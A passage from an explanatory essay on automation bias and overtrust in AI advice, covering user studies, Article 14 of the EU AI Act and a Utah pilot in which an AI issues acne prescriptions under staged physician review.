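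People apparently treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, but a language model can write one as easily for a false answer as for a true one. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model supplied sources. Sources make errors easier to catch, which helps with the first type of overtrust, and they can show users where an answer came from, which is relevant to the third.

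But a source helps only if people open it, or at least notice when it is missing. A chatbot could label each answer to show whether it searched the web or wrote the answer without looking anything up. As with the icon in Itoh's car, users would need to know what the label implies.

Other designs warn users that advice may be wrong or make them think for themselves. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. The experimenters tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving out the final answer so people had to work it out from the reasoning. These changes reduced overreliance, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the advice when it was right and rejecting it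 when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing wrongly whether to rely on the model.

A warning can reduce overreliance without helping much. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Without a warning, a user accepts 86 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. With a warning, she accepts 72 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. She avoids three errors but loses 14 right answers, so the warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 4.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (14 ÷ 3). That may be true of drug doses but probably not of film recommendations.

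A disclaimer that appears under every chatbot answer can't help a user decide which answers to trust. Expressions of uncertainty can, if the chatbot is wrong more often when it uses them. Otherwise, users who heed them will reject right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

Training doesn't reliably prevent overtrust either. In the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, doctors who had taken a course on AI still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. The experiments with the spacecraft simulator suggest adding practice in which the chatbot makes the particular mistakes that doctors will need to catch. This would address the first type of overtrust, but trainees would also need to see plenty of correct advice so that they don't become too sceptical.

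### Rules about human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some that employers use to choose between job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

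The duty to make limits understandable addresses the second type of overtrust, and the parts about malfunctions and automation bias mainly address the first. Article 13 addresses the third by requiring the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose.

Awareness is the weakest of these protections. Everyone in Bahner and colleagues' experiment knew that the aid could fail, yet most of those given only a warning overlooked the first fault it missed. A company could probably argue that a paragraph in a manual keeps its customers aware of automation bias. The company would do more good by letting overseers practise on realistic errors and giving them enough time to check. None of this is compulsory yet, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and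 2 August 2028.

Utah has taken a different approach, loosening oversight as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

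This mainly addresses the first type, because it requires a record of performance before people check less. However, the record can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious mistake among 500 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6 in 1,000. An AI that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of making none among the first 500.

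The weekly sample would then find such mistakes slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and recognised every mistake they saw, they would find one about every 50 weeks. They may also miss some, because a physician who has approved 100 sensible prescriptions in a row is in much the same position as the participants whose aid had diagnosed nine faults correctly. The organisers could test this by occasionally adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the sample and counting how many the physicians catch, as long as none reaches a patient.

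The pilot also lets the AI choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This is a form of blocking, and it addresses Itoh's second type of overtrust. It keeps the AI from prescribing a riskier drug, but not from treating a rash that isn't acne. If the pilot goes well, officials may want to extend the list, but 500 good decisions about acne creams would be poor evidence about the AI's decisions on tablets for high blood pressure. Officials would have to restart the count for each new kind of treatment to avoid a ripple effect of their own.
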